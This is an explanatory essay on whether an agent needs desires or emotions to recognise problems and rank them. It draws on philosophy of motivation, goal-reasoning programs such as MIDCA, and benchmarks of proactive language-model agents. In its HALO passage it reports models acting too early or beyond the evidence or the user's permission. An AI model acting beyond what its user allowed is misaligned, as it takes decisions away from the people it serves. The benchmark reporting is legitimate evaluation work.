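# Whether an agent needs desires and emotions to recognise problems and set priorities

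## The claim and the terms it uses

Motivation is what makes a person or animal start an activity, continue it, or leave it for another. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what it consists of, especially how much of it is desire and emotion. The disagreement extends to machines. A common argument is that nothing is a problem unless somebody wants things to be different, that wanting is emotional, and that a machine without emotions therefore cannot find problems, prioritise them or set its own goals. Some people conclude that such machines are harmless, others that they will always depend on human direction.

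Abigail Marsh, a psychologist at Georgetown University, gave a clear version of the argument's core in a 2015 essay for the website Edge, answering its annual question, *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* She reasons that to decide is to want one outcome more than another, and that "wanting is fundamentally emotional".

In people, she says, structures deep in the brain, particularly the amygdala and the nucleus accumbens, respond to cues that something good or bad may be coming, and people experience that activity as a pang of wanting. The signals then go to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, which arbitrates between the options. Marsh thinks this takes feeling because calculation can't settle many choices, such as whether to have beer or wine. She cites Elliot, a patient who kept his intelligence but could no longer make decisions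 after damage to this prefrontal region, and compares him to people so depressed that they stay in bed because they expect no enjoyment from anything. She argues that a machine that cannot feel would be in that condition permanently.

Marsh grants that thinking alone can solve problems but denies that it can make decisions. The familiar argument is broader than hers, since it also includes the claim that an unfeeling machine could not find a problem.

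Edward Slingerland, a professor of Asian studies, wrote on Edge that AI systems are tools. They may vacuum a living room, but people want the room clean and build that want into the machine. He thinks even a machine with human-level intelligence would have no direction until something else provided one. Baumeister (2015), in *Machines Think but Don't Want, and Hence Aren't Dangerous*, traces wanting to life. He argues that evolution shaped living things to survive and reproduce, so they care what happens to them in a way computers do not, and that the self that makes choices exists to get them what they need. Rhodes (2015), in *What do psychologists think about machines that think?*, reports that Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, likewise holds that evolution gave humans their emotions and that machines will not get them.

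These grounds are open to different objections. An unfeeling machine that made sensible choices would count against Marsh's argument but have little effect on Baumeister's. A machine that worked to keep itself running would be a bigger problem for Baumeister's.

### The argument in steps

None of these writers sets the whole argument out in order, but it can run like this:

1. A problem needs a desired state. Nothing is wrong with how things are unless some other way for them to be counts as better.
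2. A desired state needs a desire. Somebody has to want it.
3. Ranking problems needs emotion. Without it, no problem matters more than any other.
4. Machines have neither desires nor emotions.
5. So machines need humans to supply their goals and priorities.

Premise 2 rests on an old idea that philosophers call Humean, after David Hume. The Conscious Entities blog post *Getting Emotional* says that reasoning can find the best way to get something, but cannot settle whether it is worth wanting except by appeal to some further want. The post adds that a wish to survive and a few drives, such as avoiding pain, are enough to produce a whole web of subordinate aims.

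Marsh takes desire to be emotional already, so on her view premise 3 adds almost nothing to premise 2. Anyone who thinks desire is just a disposition to act has to argue for premise 3 separately.

Premises 1 to 4 imply, at most, that a machine has no problems or priorities of its own. The conclusion that humans must supply them also needs an assumption missing from the list, that nothing else could. But dogs got their goals from natural selection, which has no desires.

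The argument is also valid only if its terms keep the same meaning throughout. If "desire" has a weaker meaning in premise 2 than in premise 4, the conclusion does not follow even if both premises are true.

### The terms, in one kitchen

Suppose a pan of oil starts to smoke on the stove in a kitchen with a smoke alarm. A dog that missed its dinner is nosing at the food cupboard, and a worried parent, whose child is asleep upstairs, has just come in.

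A *standard* is whatever specifies how things should be for an agent. It can be a set point (the value at which a control system tries to hold a variable), a goal, a rule or a desire. The alarm's standard is a smoke threshold that the manufacturer chose. The dog's standard comes from its body, which regulates its energy supply. The parent has several standards, including a desire that the child be safe and a rule never to leave hot oil alone.

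A *problem* is a difference between how things are and how they should be by some standard, which the agent cannot remove by routine action. The hungry dog has no problem when a full bowl is in front of it, because it can just eat, but it does have one when the cupboard door is closed. A smoking pan is hardly a problem for the parent, who can turn off the heat, whereas burning oil is. The alarm is harder to classify. Its only response, sounding the horn, does not clear the air, so the difference remains. But it is debatable whether the alarm is an agent with its own standard or just a device with a standard set by its manufacturer. Defining a problem by a standard, and not by a desired state, at least keeps premise 2 from being true by definition.

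A *need* is a variable that must stay within limits for the agent to keep functioning. The dog needs energy and the parent needs breathable air. The alarm needs charge in its battery and chirps when the charge runs low, though few people would suppose that it wants a new battery. An agent can also desire something it doesn't need. The dog would happily eat chocolate, which could poison it.

This report uses *desire* in two senses. A thin desire is any state that disposes an agent to bring about what the state represents, whether or not the agent feels anything. A rich desire is a thin desire that also involves feeling, such as pleasure at the prospect or discomfort at the lack. The dog has a thin desire for food if some state in it represents food and keeps it working at the cupboard door, and a rich one if its empty stomach also bothers it.

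Philosophers arrived at something close to the thin sense of desire while thinking about people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held theory is that dispositions to act are the only essential feature of desire. On this theory, if Nora desires tea, she is disposed to get herself some. Good feelings about tea usually accompany her desire but aren't part of it. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, describes a related account, which identifies desire by its role, together with belief, in producing action.

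In *Desire*, Schroeder (2006) lists three main competing answers to what is central to desire: that it leads to action, that it involves pleasure, or that it opens us to learning from reward. The pleasure theory is close to the rich sense. The reward theory fits neither sense neatly, because learning from reward differs from being disposed to act and may or may not involve feeling.

In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers holds that affective desires are distinct from goal states, and that many philosophers conflate the two. He also holds that valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a state, plays a part in nearly all decision making. If he is right, Marsh is close to the truth about how people decide, but not every goal is an emotional want.

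The argument needs a single sense of "desire" in which premises 2 and 4 both hold. In the thin sense, premise 2 is fairly easy to accept, but premise 4 is doubtful. If the alarm had a valve that cut the gas and kept it off until the air cleared, it would have a state that tracks smoke and disposes it to bring about clean air, which is at least a candidate for a thin desire. In the rich sense, premise 4 seems much more secure, but premise 2 becomes doubtful because it is unclear why a standard should have to involve feeling.

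"Emotion" is ambiguous in a similar way. *Affect* is the general class of good-or-bad states, including emotions, moods, pleasure, pain and bodily feelings such as hunger. An *emotion* is a short affective episode that is about something and changes attention, bodily state and readiness to act. The dog's hunger is an affect but not an emotion. The parent's fear when the oil catches fire is an emotion because it is about the fire and the child, makes the parent forget the dog, and makes the parent's heart race.

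The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio draws a related distinction between basic feelings that help regulate the body and more complex emotional ones, as The Common Reader's *Maybe Consciousness Is Not That Hard* explains. A reader commenting on Conscious Entities agrees that an AI must have some version of emotion if the word means basic urges made up of valence, arousal and reflex, but not if it means the complex, socially learned states that people build on those urges. Premise 3 is much easier to defend if basic urges such as hunger count as emotions.

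A *feeling* is the conscious experience of an affective state. A *functional emotion* is a state that plays some of an emotion's causal roles, whether or not anyone feels it. Suppose the alarm detects smoke, then stops its self-test, samples the air ten times as often and prepares to call the fire brigade. These changes resemble what fear does to the parent's attention and readiness, but they can be described without assuming that the alarm is frightened.

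It is disputed whether such a state is an emotion or only a substitute for one. In *Can Machines Have Emotions*, Vaidya (2025) argues from the way people regulate their emotions that neither a felt quality nor a bodily profile is essential to anger. On that view, the lack of a racing heart or an inner experience would not rule out anger in a machine.

People often take premise 4 for granted, mostly because they have feeling in mind. Marsh thought machines were unlikely to feel emotion soon, because neuroscientists understood so little about where experience comes from. Seth, in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, argues on more principled grounds that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, is sceptical and discusses ten features that are only *possibly* essential to consciousness, which suggests that researchers are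 far from an agreed test. These arguments concern feeling, so they bear on rich desires but not thin ones.

### Three readings of "needed"

Part of premise 3 is the claim that putting the fire before the dog's dinner requires emotion. This claim could mean any of three things, and whether it is true depends on which one is meant.

If the claim that ranking requires emotion is read as a definition, it means that nothing counts as ranking unless emotion is involved, just as nobody counts as a widow without having had a spouse. The evidence for or against this reading is conceptual, so brain scans cannot help settle it. A single clear case of ranking without emotion would refute it. A smoke alarm seems to be such a case. A simple circuit can let its smoke signal override its low-battery chirp, which puts one matter ahead of another without emotion. On this reading, the claim is false unless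 "ranking" means more than ordering.

As a claim about human brains, it means that people use emotion to rank tasks, and rank them badly or not at all without it. This may well be true of the parent. Perhaps fear pulls the parent's attention off the dog, and a fearless parent would stand there comparing the two tasks. Or perhaps a fearless parent would reason to the same answer a second later. Researchers can find out by studying people whose emotions have changed because of illness, injury or drugs, and by recording what healthy brains do during a choice.

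*Descartes Error*, a set of lecture notes on Damasio's book of that name, quotes him as saying that the brain systems that serve reasoning and decision making are also involved in emotion and feeling. We would expect this overlap if decisions depend on emotion, but also if two separate functions happened to use the same tissue, in which case an injury could disable both at once.

Marsh's essay shifts between these readings. Her evidence is about human patients, but her conclusion covers any "entity" that cannot generate the experience of wanting. That conclusion requires a further premise, either that nothing counts as a decision without felt wanting or that no other mechanism could do what felt wanting does. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who also wrote for Edge, left the matter open by asking whether suffering must be part of any genuine intelligence or is a contingent result of how evolution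 made us.

The remaining reading is a claim about design, that an agent with emotion, or something like it, ranks its problems better, faster or with fewer resources than one without. The claim can range from "it helps a bit" to "no workable design can do without it", and whether it holds depends on the circumstances. For an alarm with two signals, a fixed override is enough. If the household also has a ringing doorbell, a crying child and a strange smell that no designer foresaw, some general state of urgency might start to be useful.

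Most arguments about the design reading use imagined cases. In one reported on the blog Conscious Entities, the neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa imagines a car that has broken down in the desert, where a sense of urgency would push a person towards a quick fix while a calm AI wasted time on a proper repair. The blog's author replies that it is possible to understand the urgency and stay calm, and that panic might prevent any repair. One commenter agrees with Pessoa, arguing that most decisions are too complex to calculate in the time available and that people who cannot feel pain injure themselves even when they are careful.

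Animals provide some evidence, but it is hard to interpret. SelfAwarePatterns' *AI intelligence, consciousness, and sentience* (2024) describes animal feeling as a specific kind of automatic reaction, which the animal can override but not switch off, and which keeps using energy until it fades. The post attributes this to a history of predators and prey in which the faster mover usually won, and raises the question of whether there is reason to build machines the same way. That emotion evolved is some reason to think it was useful, but evolution also produced flaws, such as bad backs in humans. A more direct test would be to build two agents that differ only in whether they have an emotion-like state, give them the same time and energy, and compare how well they cope with the kitchen.

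A premise can also be true by definition and of little use otherwise. If someone defines "problem" as an unfulfilled desire in the rich sense, premises 1 and 2 are true, and an alarm that feels nothing has no problem when the kitchen fills with smoke. But the definition doesn't change the smoke concentration at which the alarm goes off or how the parent responds.

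## How an agent detects that a problem exists

A smoke alarm detects a problem by comparing a measurement with a threshold. Most accounts of problem detection in people, animals and machines also involve a comparison, but they differ on what the agent compares and how much of the work of detection someone else has already done for it.

### The classical account

In the late 1950s, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon began writing programs that solved problems, and offered them as explanations of how people do it. As Ohlsson explains in *The Problems with Problem Solving* (2012), they thought a person tackles an unfamiliar problem by searching a *problem space*, made up of a mental representation of the problem, a goal, and the actions the person will consider. The person imagines taking different actions, evaluates where each would lead, and backs up when the result looks bad.

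On this account, a problem is an initial state plus a goal state, and solving it means getting from one to the other. Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver did this by *means-ends analysis*. The program compared the current state with the goal, picked a difference, and looked in a table for an action that reduces differences of that kind. If something prevented the action, removing the obstacle became a subgoal, which the program tackled the same way. Newell and Simon's example was a parent who wants to take a son to nursery school. The difference is distance, and a car reduces distance. But the car won't start without a new battery, so getting a battery becomes a subgoal. The chain continues until it reaches something the parent can do right away, such as phoning a garage.

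A control loop works in a similar way but is much simpler. A sensor measures a variable, a comparator calculates the difference between the measurement and the set point, and this error signal drives a device that pushes the variable back towards the set point. In a room with an air conditioner, if T is the measured temperature and S the set point, the error is e = T − S. A simple controller sets the cooling power u in proportion to the error, so u = K × e. With a set point of 22 °C, a reading of 24 °C and K at 1.5 kilowatts per degree, the controller sets the cooling power to 3 kilowatts. As the room cools, the error and the cooling power both shrink.

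Whether or not a set point is a kind of desire, most errors in a loop like this are not problems, because the loop removes them by routine action. But suppose the air conditioner can deliver at most 6 kilowatts and reaches full power at 26 °C. If the room keeps getting hotter, routine action has failed. The loop does not detect this failure and keeps running the air conditioner at full power, just as it would on an ordinary hot afternoon. To detect the problem and not just the error, the controller needs a further comparison, such as a timer that trips when the error has stayed above 4 °C for half an hour.

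### Cox's objection

The AI researcher Michael Cox (2020), in *The Problem with Problems*, objects that in the classical account, the agent receives its problem ready-made. Planning researchers usually write a problem as a triple, P = (Σ, s₀, g), where Σ is a model of what actions do, s₀ is the initial state and g is the goal. The triple does not include what is wrong with s₀ or why g would be better, so only the researcher knows why it counts as a problem.

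Cox's example is blocksworld, a standard test in which a program rearranges blocks on a table. A planner whose goal is to have block A on block B will work out how to put it there, and will adapt its plan if the blocks move, but it has no reason to value that arrangement over any other. Cox calls this a puzzle. If the blocks are instead the walls of a house, and the planner has to add a triangular block as the roof, it faces a problem, because something is at stake. Without the roof, rain would damage whatever is inside. An agent that represented the connection between the missing roof and the damage could explain why the roof should go on.

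Cox therefore defines a problem differently, as a situation in which there is a significant risk that an agent will lose the ability to achieve its current or future goals, or to choose and carry out particular actions. Because future goals count, a homeowner whose neighbourhood fills up with overgrown lawns and abandoned cars has a problem on Cox's view even if she has no wish to sell, since she might want to later and would get less for the house. Similarly, older factory workers have a problem when new machinery arrives that they don't know how to use.

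In his notation, a problem starts with four things: the state the agent observes, the state it expected, its background knowledge, and a record of its goals, plans and actions so far. To solve it, the agent has to supply an explanation of what went wrong, a new goal that would put it right, and a plan for achieving that goal.

This definition improves on the triple, but it still needs a standard. It replaces a particular goal with the very general one of keeping options open, and one can ask why that matters just as one can ask why block A should be on block B. The definition is also very broad, because almost everything an agent does closes off some option. A lot therefore depends on the word "significant", for which Cox gives no threshold. Still, the homeowner is a difficult case for the view that a problem is an unmet desire. She has no unmet desire to sell, yet it seems reasonable to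 say that something is going wrong for her.

In *From Problem Solving to Problem Posing*, Choe and Mann (2012) had already made a similar complaint. They argued that AI programs were good at solving problems but relied on human designers to formulate them. They thought the easiest place to start might be recognising a problem when it happens, such as a stove on fire. They also wanted machines to question whether an existing problem rests on false assumptions, and to pose new problems that lead towards an overall goal.

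### From a surprise to a new goal

Researchers in a field called goal reasoning have tried to build agents that recognise problems as they arise. Cox's own program, MIDCA, runs through a repeating cycle of perceiving, interpreting, evaluating, choosing goals, planning and acting. The steps that matter for finding problems are these:

1. *Expect.* The agent uses its model of what actions do to predict the next state.
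2. *Observe.* It takes in the state that actually results.
3. *Notice an anomaly.* It compares the two and finds something in the observed state that conflicts with the prediction.
4. *Explain.* It looks for a cause of the anomaly.
5. *Formulate a goal.* If the anomaly matters, the agent adds a goal that deals with it, often by removing the cause, and then revises its plan.

Cox demonstrates the cycle with a simulated underwater vehicle that clears mines from a harbour. Ships will cross the harbour along a single lane, and the vehicle's initial goals include clearing two areas of that lane where mines are likely. On the way to the first area, the vehicle's sonar detects a mine outside the lane. MIDCA had not expected a mine there, so it looks for an explanation and settles on an enemy minelayer. The mine poses no danger to the ships, so MIDCA only adds a goal of avoiding it. Later, between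 the two areas, the vehicle detects another unexpected mine. MIDCA explains it the same way, but this mine is inside the lane, so MIDCA adds a goal of clearing it and adds the necessary steps to its plan. People had given MIDCA its original goals, but not the goal of clearing this mine.

Cox admits that it is hard to separate true problems from minor discrepancies. Kondrakunta, Gogineni and colleagues try to do this in *Problem Recognition, Explanation and Goal Formulation*. They give the example of unexpected loud music, which is a problem for someone studying for an exam but not for someone doing her laundry. On their definition, an anomaly is a problem only if it restricts a goal already on the agent's agenda, meaning that no plan can achieve the goal without first removing the anomaly. This is narrower than Cox's definition because it leaves out goals the agent might have later.

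Kondrakunta and colleagues compared three agents. A baseline agent pursued its original goals and ignored all anomalies, an eager agent tried to fix every anomaly it met, and a selective agent dealt only with the anomalies it classified as problems. In one experiment, each agent controlled a mine-clearing vehicle while six ships waited to cross. The researchers varied the density of the mines and the vehicle's head start, from zero to two seconds of simulated time, and averaged the results over ten runs of each scenario. With no head start, few ships got through with any of the agents. With a head start of half a second or one second, the selective agent got two more ships through than the eager agent at medium and high mine densities, because the eager agent spent time on mines outside the ships' lane. At low density the two did almost equally well, because there were few irrelevant mines.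 After 1.5 seconds, every agent had done all the clearing it would do.

In the other experiment, the agent ran an imaginary institution and tried to improve its reputation by introducing 200 policies, at $25 each, from a budget of $4,000. Employees objected to some of the policies, and the agent could either pay to settle a dispute or ignore it. Under the simulation's rules, ignoring a small dispute hurt the institution's reputation much less than ignoring a large one. On an intensity scale from 1 to 100, ignoring a dispute of intensity 30 lowered reputation by 0.3 points, while ignoring one of intensity 90 lowered it by 11.7. A policy that nobody disputed raised reputation by 5 points.

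The baseline agent's reputation was negative by the fiftieth policy. The selective agent was slightly behind the eager one between about the 50th and 120th policies because it left the milder disputes unsettled. But the eager agent ran out of money around the 140th policy and its reputation began to fall, while the selective agent could still afford to settle the disputes that mattered. Kondrakunta and colleagues note that an agent with unlimited resources would not need to be selective.

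These results show that ignoring harmless anomalies saves time and money, but they are weaker evidence that a program can work out for itself which anomalies are harmless. In the mine-clearing runs, the agent looked for a match in a library of explanation patterns that the researchers had written by hand, rather than searching all possible plans to see whether an anomaly blocked a goal. If nothing matched, it treated the anomaly as harmless. So people had decided in advance what kind of mine was a problem. The agent applied that decision to mines nobody had told it about, and it needed nothing like an emotion to do so.

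### A hot server room

Suppose an agent looks after a server room. It expects a temperature of 22 °C, but the sensor reads 31 °C, so the discrepancy is 9 °C. The temperature is rising by 2 °C an hour.

The agent has a goal of completing a backup by six o'clock, and the servers shut themselves down at 35 °C. At the current rate, they will reach that temperature at four o'clock, two hours before the backup finishes. The agent checks the cooling system, finds that the compressor is drawing no power, and concludes that this is why the room is heating up. If the backup can only run on these servers, no plan for finishing it will work while the room keeps heating up, so the anomaly is a problem by Kondrakunta and colleagues' definition. The agent adds a goal of restoring the cooling and has two hours to achieve it, perhaps by restarting the compressor or waking a technician.

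Suppose instead that staff moved the servers to another building yesterday and the backup is running there. The sensor still reads 31 °C, the agent still expected 22 °C, and the compressor has still stopped. But no goal on the agenda depends on the temperature of an empty room, so the anomaly is harmless. The agent should change its expectation so that the same reading doesn't set off another investigation tomorrow night. A thermostat set to 22 °C would register an error of 9 °C and call for cooling whether or not the servers were in the room.

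Changing the details reveals two weaknesses in the stricter definition. First, if the agent could finish the backup without fixing the heat by copying everything to machines elsewhere, the heat would not count as a problem, even if that plan were slow and expensive. Cox's definition handles this case better, because the agent has lost a good option. Second, if the agent had known since Monday that the compressor would fail tonight, it would have predicted 31 °C. With no anomaly, the cycle would never start, even though the heat would still stop the backup. An agent therefore also needs to compare its predictions with its goals, because surprise is a useful sign of a possible problem but isn't what makes something a problem.

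### Conflicts between beliefs

If a second thermometer hangs beside the first in the empty room and reads 22 °C while the first reads 31 °C, they can't both be right. The disagreement looks like a problem even if nobody minds how warm the room is.

Some philosophers of science think that many problems consist of a relation between beliefs. Karl Popper, in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), held that science starts from problems rather than neutral observations, and that problems arise when a theory contradicts itself, another theory, or what people observe. Larry Laudan, in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), distinguished empirical problems, which concern things in the world that need explaining, from conceptual problems, which concern the theories themselves. A theory has a conceptual problem if it is inconsistent or vague, or if it conflicts with another theory that scientists have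 good reason to accept. On this view, it isn't obvious that a problem has to involve an unmet desire.

One reply is that consistency is itself a standard, so a contradiction is a problem for an agent only if it violates some rule or aim the agent has. A temperature logger can store two conflicting readings in separate columns without reporting an error, unless it has a rule that they must agree. Similarly, people often hold contradictory beliefs for years because they never compare them.

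The reply seems right, but it doesn't help the common argument much. It defends the idea that every problem involves a standard without showing that the standard has to be a desire. A database can enforce consistency with a rule, such as one that rejects a second date of birth for the same person. Perhaps scientists care about contradictions only because they want the truth, but that wouldn't show that other agents need a desire to detect them.

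### Does doubt have to be felt?

In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), Charles Sanders Peirce described doubt as an uneasy, dissatisfied state that people struggle to escape, and he called that struggle inquiry. The doubt has to be real, so merely writing down a question does not start inquiry, and a contradiction on paper would not be enough either. John Dewey, in *How We Think* (1910), also held that reflective thought begins with a felt difficulty, before the thinker has located or defined the problem. He relied less on the feeling in his later *Logic* (1938), where he held that the situation itself is doubtful and that doubt is pathological when no actual situation calls for it.

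Peirce and Dewey were describing people, and human inquiry could start with a feeling even though MIDCA's does not. If it does, mistakes should feel bad, and dulling that feeling should make people worse at noticing their mistakes. Psychologists have tested parts of these predictions by recording the brain's response to errors. When people press the wrong key in a fast reaction task, electrodes over the front of the scalp detect a sharp negative voltage within about a tenth of a second. Researchers call this the error-related negativity, and many trace it to the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes.

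Inzlicht and Al-Khindi (2012), in *ERN and the Placebo*, gave students a harmless drink before a task that required them to respond to one cue but not another. They told some students that the drink could make them anxious, so that these students could blame it for any unease their mistakes caused. Those students showed a smaller error signal than students who expected no side effects, which suggested that the signal partly reflects distress. Inzlicht, Bartholow and Hirsh (2015), in *Emotional Foundations of Cognitive Control*, argued that conflicts between goals produce flashes of negative affect, which draw attention to the conflict and give people the energy to deal with it.

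Rodilla, Beauducel and Leue (2016) repeated the drink experiment with about a hundred students and found no difference in the error signal between the two groups. The original result was also limited evidence for Peirce, because the students with the weaker signal performed the task about as well as the others. If detecting errors depended on the affect, one might expect those students to have done worse.

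There is better evidence that mistakes are unpleasant. In *Errors Are Aversive*, Hajcak and Foti (2008) found that people startle more strongly at a sudden noise just after making a mistake than after a correct response, and that the difference is greater in people with larger error signals. But the unpleasantness could result from detecting the error. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues (2001) asked people to look away from a cue that appeared suddenly on a screen. People sometimes glanced at the cue without realising, and the error signal was about as large for those glances as for the ones they noticed. Later studies of unnoticed errors have given mixed results, but if this finding is right, the brain can register an error without the person feeling any doubt. Registering the error could still involve affect that the person doesn't feel.

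### Problems nobody mentioned

Language-model agents, which can use tools such as email and databases, are a harder case than MIDCA because nobody writes out a list of explanation patterns for everything that might go wrong in an office. Several recent benchmarks test whether these agents find problems that the user has not pointed out. The benchmarks measure what the agents do, so they can't show whether something emotion-like inside the model helps it find problems.

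*Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) introduces PROBE, a benchmark built from 1,000 imaginary workplaces. Each workplace contains 70 to 81 emails, calendar entries and documents, totalling about 108,000 tokens on average. Some of these items contain evidence of one hidden obstacle, such as a deliverable that somebody is still waiting for. The agent has to find the relevant items, identify the obstacle and choose the one action that would resolve it from around 25 possibilities. The best models at the time, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored 40% on choosing and specifying the action. No model scored above 43% on identifying the obstacle, and when models got this wrong, they had the root cause wrong in 74% of cases on average.

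Three people who tried 25 samples each scored 71% on identification, but the irrelevant documents had been removed and the rest summarised, so their scores are not directly comparable. PROBE also makes detection easier by requiring the agent to name an obstacle, which tells it that one exists.

The later benchmark in *TIDE* (2026) doesn't reveal how many problems there are. It uses workplaces of the same kind with four to six problems each, and real software repositories with two to 41 known bugs present at the same time. A model that reads everything once tends to settle on the most obvious problems. TIDE prompts the model for a few problems at a time, then shows it what it has already found and prompts it again. It also gives the model templates drawn from solved cases, such as "two versions of a report disagree and somebody has to sign one off soon". The table scores each model out of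 100 on how well it identified the hidden problems.

| Model | Workplaces, one pass | Workplaces, TIDE | Repositories, one pass | Repositories, TIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 47.9 | 67.6 | 11.2 | 17.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 43.0 | 70.1 | 13.3 | 21.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.5 | 35.8 | 9.9 | 14.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 Flash | 32.4 | 50.5 | 5.3 | 9.6 |

Much like the explanation patterns in the mine-clearing agent, the templates specify what sort of thing counts as a problem, but the model extracts them from past cases itself. Even with the templates, the models missed most of the bugs, perhaps because a bug is a departure from what the programmer intended, and the code doesn't always make that intention clear.

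In some tests, the agent's only job is to look for problems. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) instead examines whether agents notice problems while doing another task. Kraishan ran 1,920 trials with six models and made one tool fail partway through most of them. The tool returned either an explicit error or a plausible but wrong value, such as a number off by 20 to 60%. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error but in only 58.8% of trials with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where Kraishan had changed nothing, partly because the simulated tools produce real errors of their own. Telling agents to check every result made no difference to detection.

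An explicit error message reports a discrepancy that somebody else has already found. To catch a wrong number, the agent needs its own expectation of what the number should be, and forming that expectation is the first step in the goal-reasoning cycle. Kraishan also found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families but changed their plans 10.4 points more often. Neither group recovered more often than the other. Kraishan measured noticing by having another model read what the agent said next, so an agent that spotted a fault and worked around it without comment would count as having missed it.

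An agent that helps without being asked can also go wrong by seeing problems where there are none. *ProEvent* (2026) measures both this mistake and the failure to act when action is needed. The false detection rate is the share of moments needing no action at which the agent acts anyway, and the missed need rate is the share of moments needing action at which it does nothing. An agent could get a false detection rate of zero by never acting, or a missed need rate of zero by always acting, so the two rates have to be considered together.

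*HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including several released this year, on deciding whether to act or stay silent. The simulated users have email, calendars, chats, contacts and wallets, and events arrive one at a time. At each checkpoint, the model can search for more information before it decides. Twenty annotators judged 8,000 responses, and accepted silence where there was nothing useful to do. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, with 72.88% of its responses acceptable, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 69.75%. The best open-source model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, reached 56.63%.

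Most of the 3,575 responses that annotators rejected (61.20%) came too early or went further than the evidence or the user's permission allowed. Qwen3.8-27B almost never stayed silent, and never did so wrongly, but annotators accepted only 55.13% of its responses. Like Kondrakunta and colleagues' eager agent, many of these models respond to anything that might be a problem. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), which covers 23 combinations of models and the software that runs them, likewise reports that agents particularly struggle to put off competing work.

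HALO's scenarios are artificial, and only one annotator judged each response, so small differences between models don't mean much. But one result suggests that models detect problems better when they first read relevant records or files. Annotators accepted 59.0% of the reminders that models sent users after such reading, and 40.8% of the others. The gap was smaller, about 9 points, when Pei and colleagues compared responses at the same checkpoints and allowed for differences between models. They did not randomly assign models to read the files, so the reading may not have made the reminders better.

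## Whether a problem requires a desire

The mine-clearing vehicle, the server-room agent and the language models all needed a standard before they could find anything wrong. According to premise 2 of the common argument, every such standard is something that somebody wants. The best-known philosophical support for this premise is the Humean theory of motivation, which holds that people act only when they have a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. On this theory, if Ana wakes in a cold house and goes downstairs to start the boiler, she does so because she wants to be warm and believes the boiler will warm the house. She would not start the boiler if she lacked either the desire or the belief.

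Philosophers used to call this the standard theory. A review of the book *Humean Nature* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews says those days are "long gone", so the theory's reputation is not enough to support premise 2.

### Hume's argument

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume argues that reasoning either works out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, or finds out what causes what. A merchant adds up what he owes, but only because he has some purpose, such as paying the debt. Learning that one thing causes another likewise doesn't affect what people do if they care about neither. So reason can direct an impulse but can't produce one. Hume adds that reason can't hold back a passion either, because only an opposing impulse could do that. He concludes that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

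Hume uses "passion" broadly, to cover desires and aversions as well as anger and fear. He thinks a passion is unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief or leads someone to choose means that won't work. Someone who longs for a fruit because she expects it to taste good will stop longing for it once she learns that it doesn't. But Hume thinks it would not be contrary to reason for a man with no false beliefs to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on his finger.

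Hume's view appeals to people who doubt that machines can have priorities. If he is right, a machine could know everything about boilers and frozen pipes, and that knowledge alone would never make it turn the heating on.

### Smith's argument from direction of fit

Hume mostly asserts that reasoning without passion leaves people unmoved. Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, tries to derive the need for desire from what it is to act for a reason. His argument uses *direction of fit*, an idea many philosophers trace to Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a shopping list. If milk is on the list but not in the bag, the mistake is in the shopping, whereas if milk is on the receipt but not in the bag, the mistake is in the receipt. A belief is like the receipt because it is supposed to match the world, while a desire is like the list because the world is supposed to match it.

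Smith's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who acts for a reason has a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.
3. To be in a state that the world must fit is to have a desire.
4. So anyone who acts for a reason has a desire.

Step 1 concerns *motivating reasons*, the psychological states that explain an action by showing what the person was trying to do. Pepper can cause a sneeze, but it isn't the sneezer's reason for sneezing. Someone who hums for no further purpose still has humming as a goal.

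Step 2 is also plausible. Finding the house cold would show that Ana was mistaken if she believed it was warm, but it wouldn't show that her goal of having a warm house is wrong.

Most of the difficulty is in step 3. Smith explains direction of fit in terms of dispositions. Roughly, a belief that the house is warm tends to disappear when the person perceives that the house is cold, while a desire for a warm house tends to persist and dispose the person to heat it. But some beliefs persist despite plenty of contrary evidence, and some desires fade when they seem unlikely to be satisfied. A football fan, for example, may stop caring who wins once his team is three goals down. *Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012) restates a standard objection to Smith's analysis and proposes a normative account instead, on which direction of fit concerns what ought to happen rather than what tends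 to happen.

The argument may equivocate on "must fit". Step 2 is easiest to accept if the phrase is normative, since a goal specifies how the world should be. Step 3 is easiest to accept if it is causal, since people associate desire with being moved to change things. But someone might have a state of the normative kind that does not move her at all. And if any state that the world ought to fit counts as a desire, then rules and set points may count too, and premise 2 of the common argument is true by definition.

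Smith also departs from Hume in one respect. Hume held that a passion represents nothing, so a person's anger no more refers to something else than his height does. On Smith's theory, a desire must represent a way for things to be, or the world would have nothing to fit. This makes his theory easier to apply to machines, which can have representations even if they have no passions.

### Can a belief do the work alone?

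Thomas Nagel, in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), accepts that every intentional action involves a desire but denies that the desire always explains the action. He distinguishes desires that people simply find themselves with, such as hunger, from *motivated desires*, which they have for a reason. When someone hungry finds the fridge empty, hunger motivates a desire to go shopping. Nagel thinks that other motivated desires need no earlier desire to motivate them. For example, a woman with no toothache books a dental appointment because she believes she will otherwise be in pain next month. On Nagel's view, she wants to go, but this may follow merely from her pursuing the appointment as a goal. Her recognition that her future pain gives her a reason now explains both the desire and the booking.

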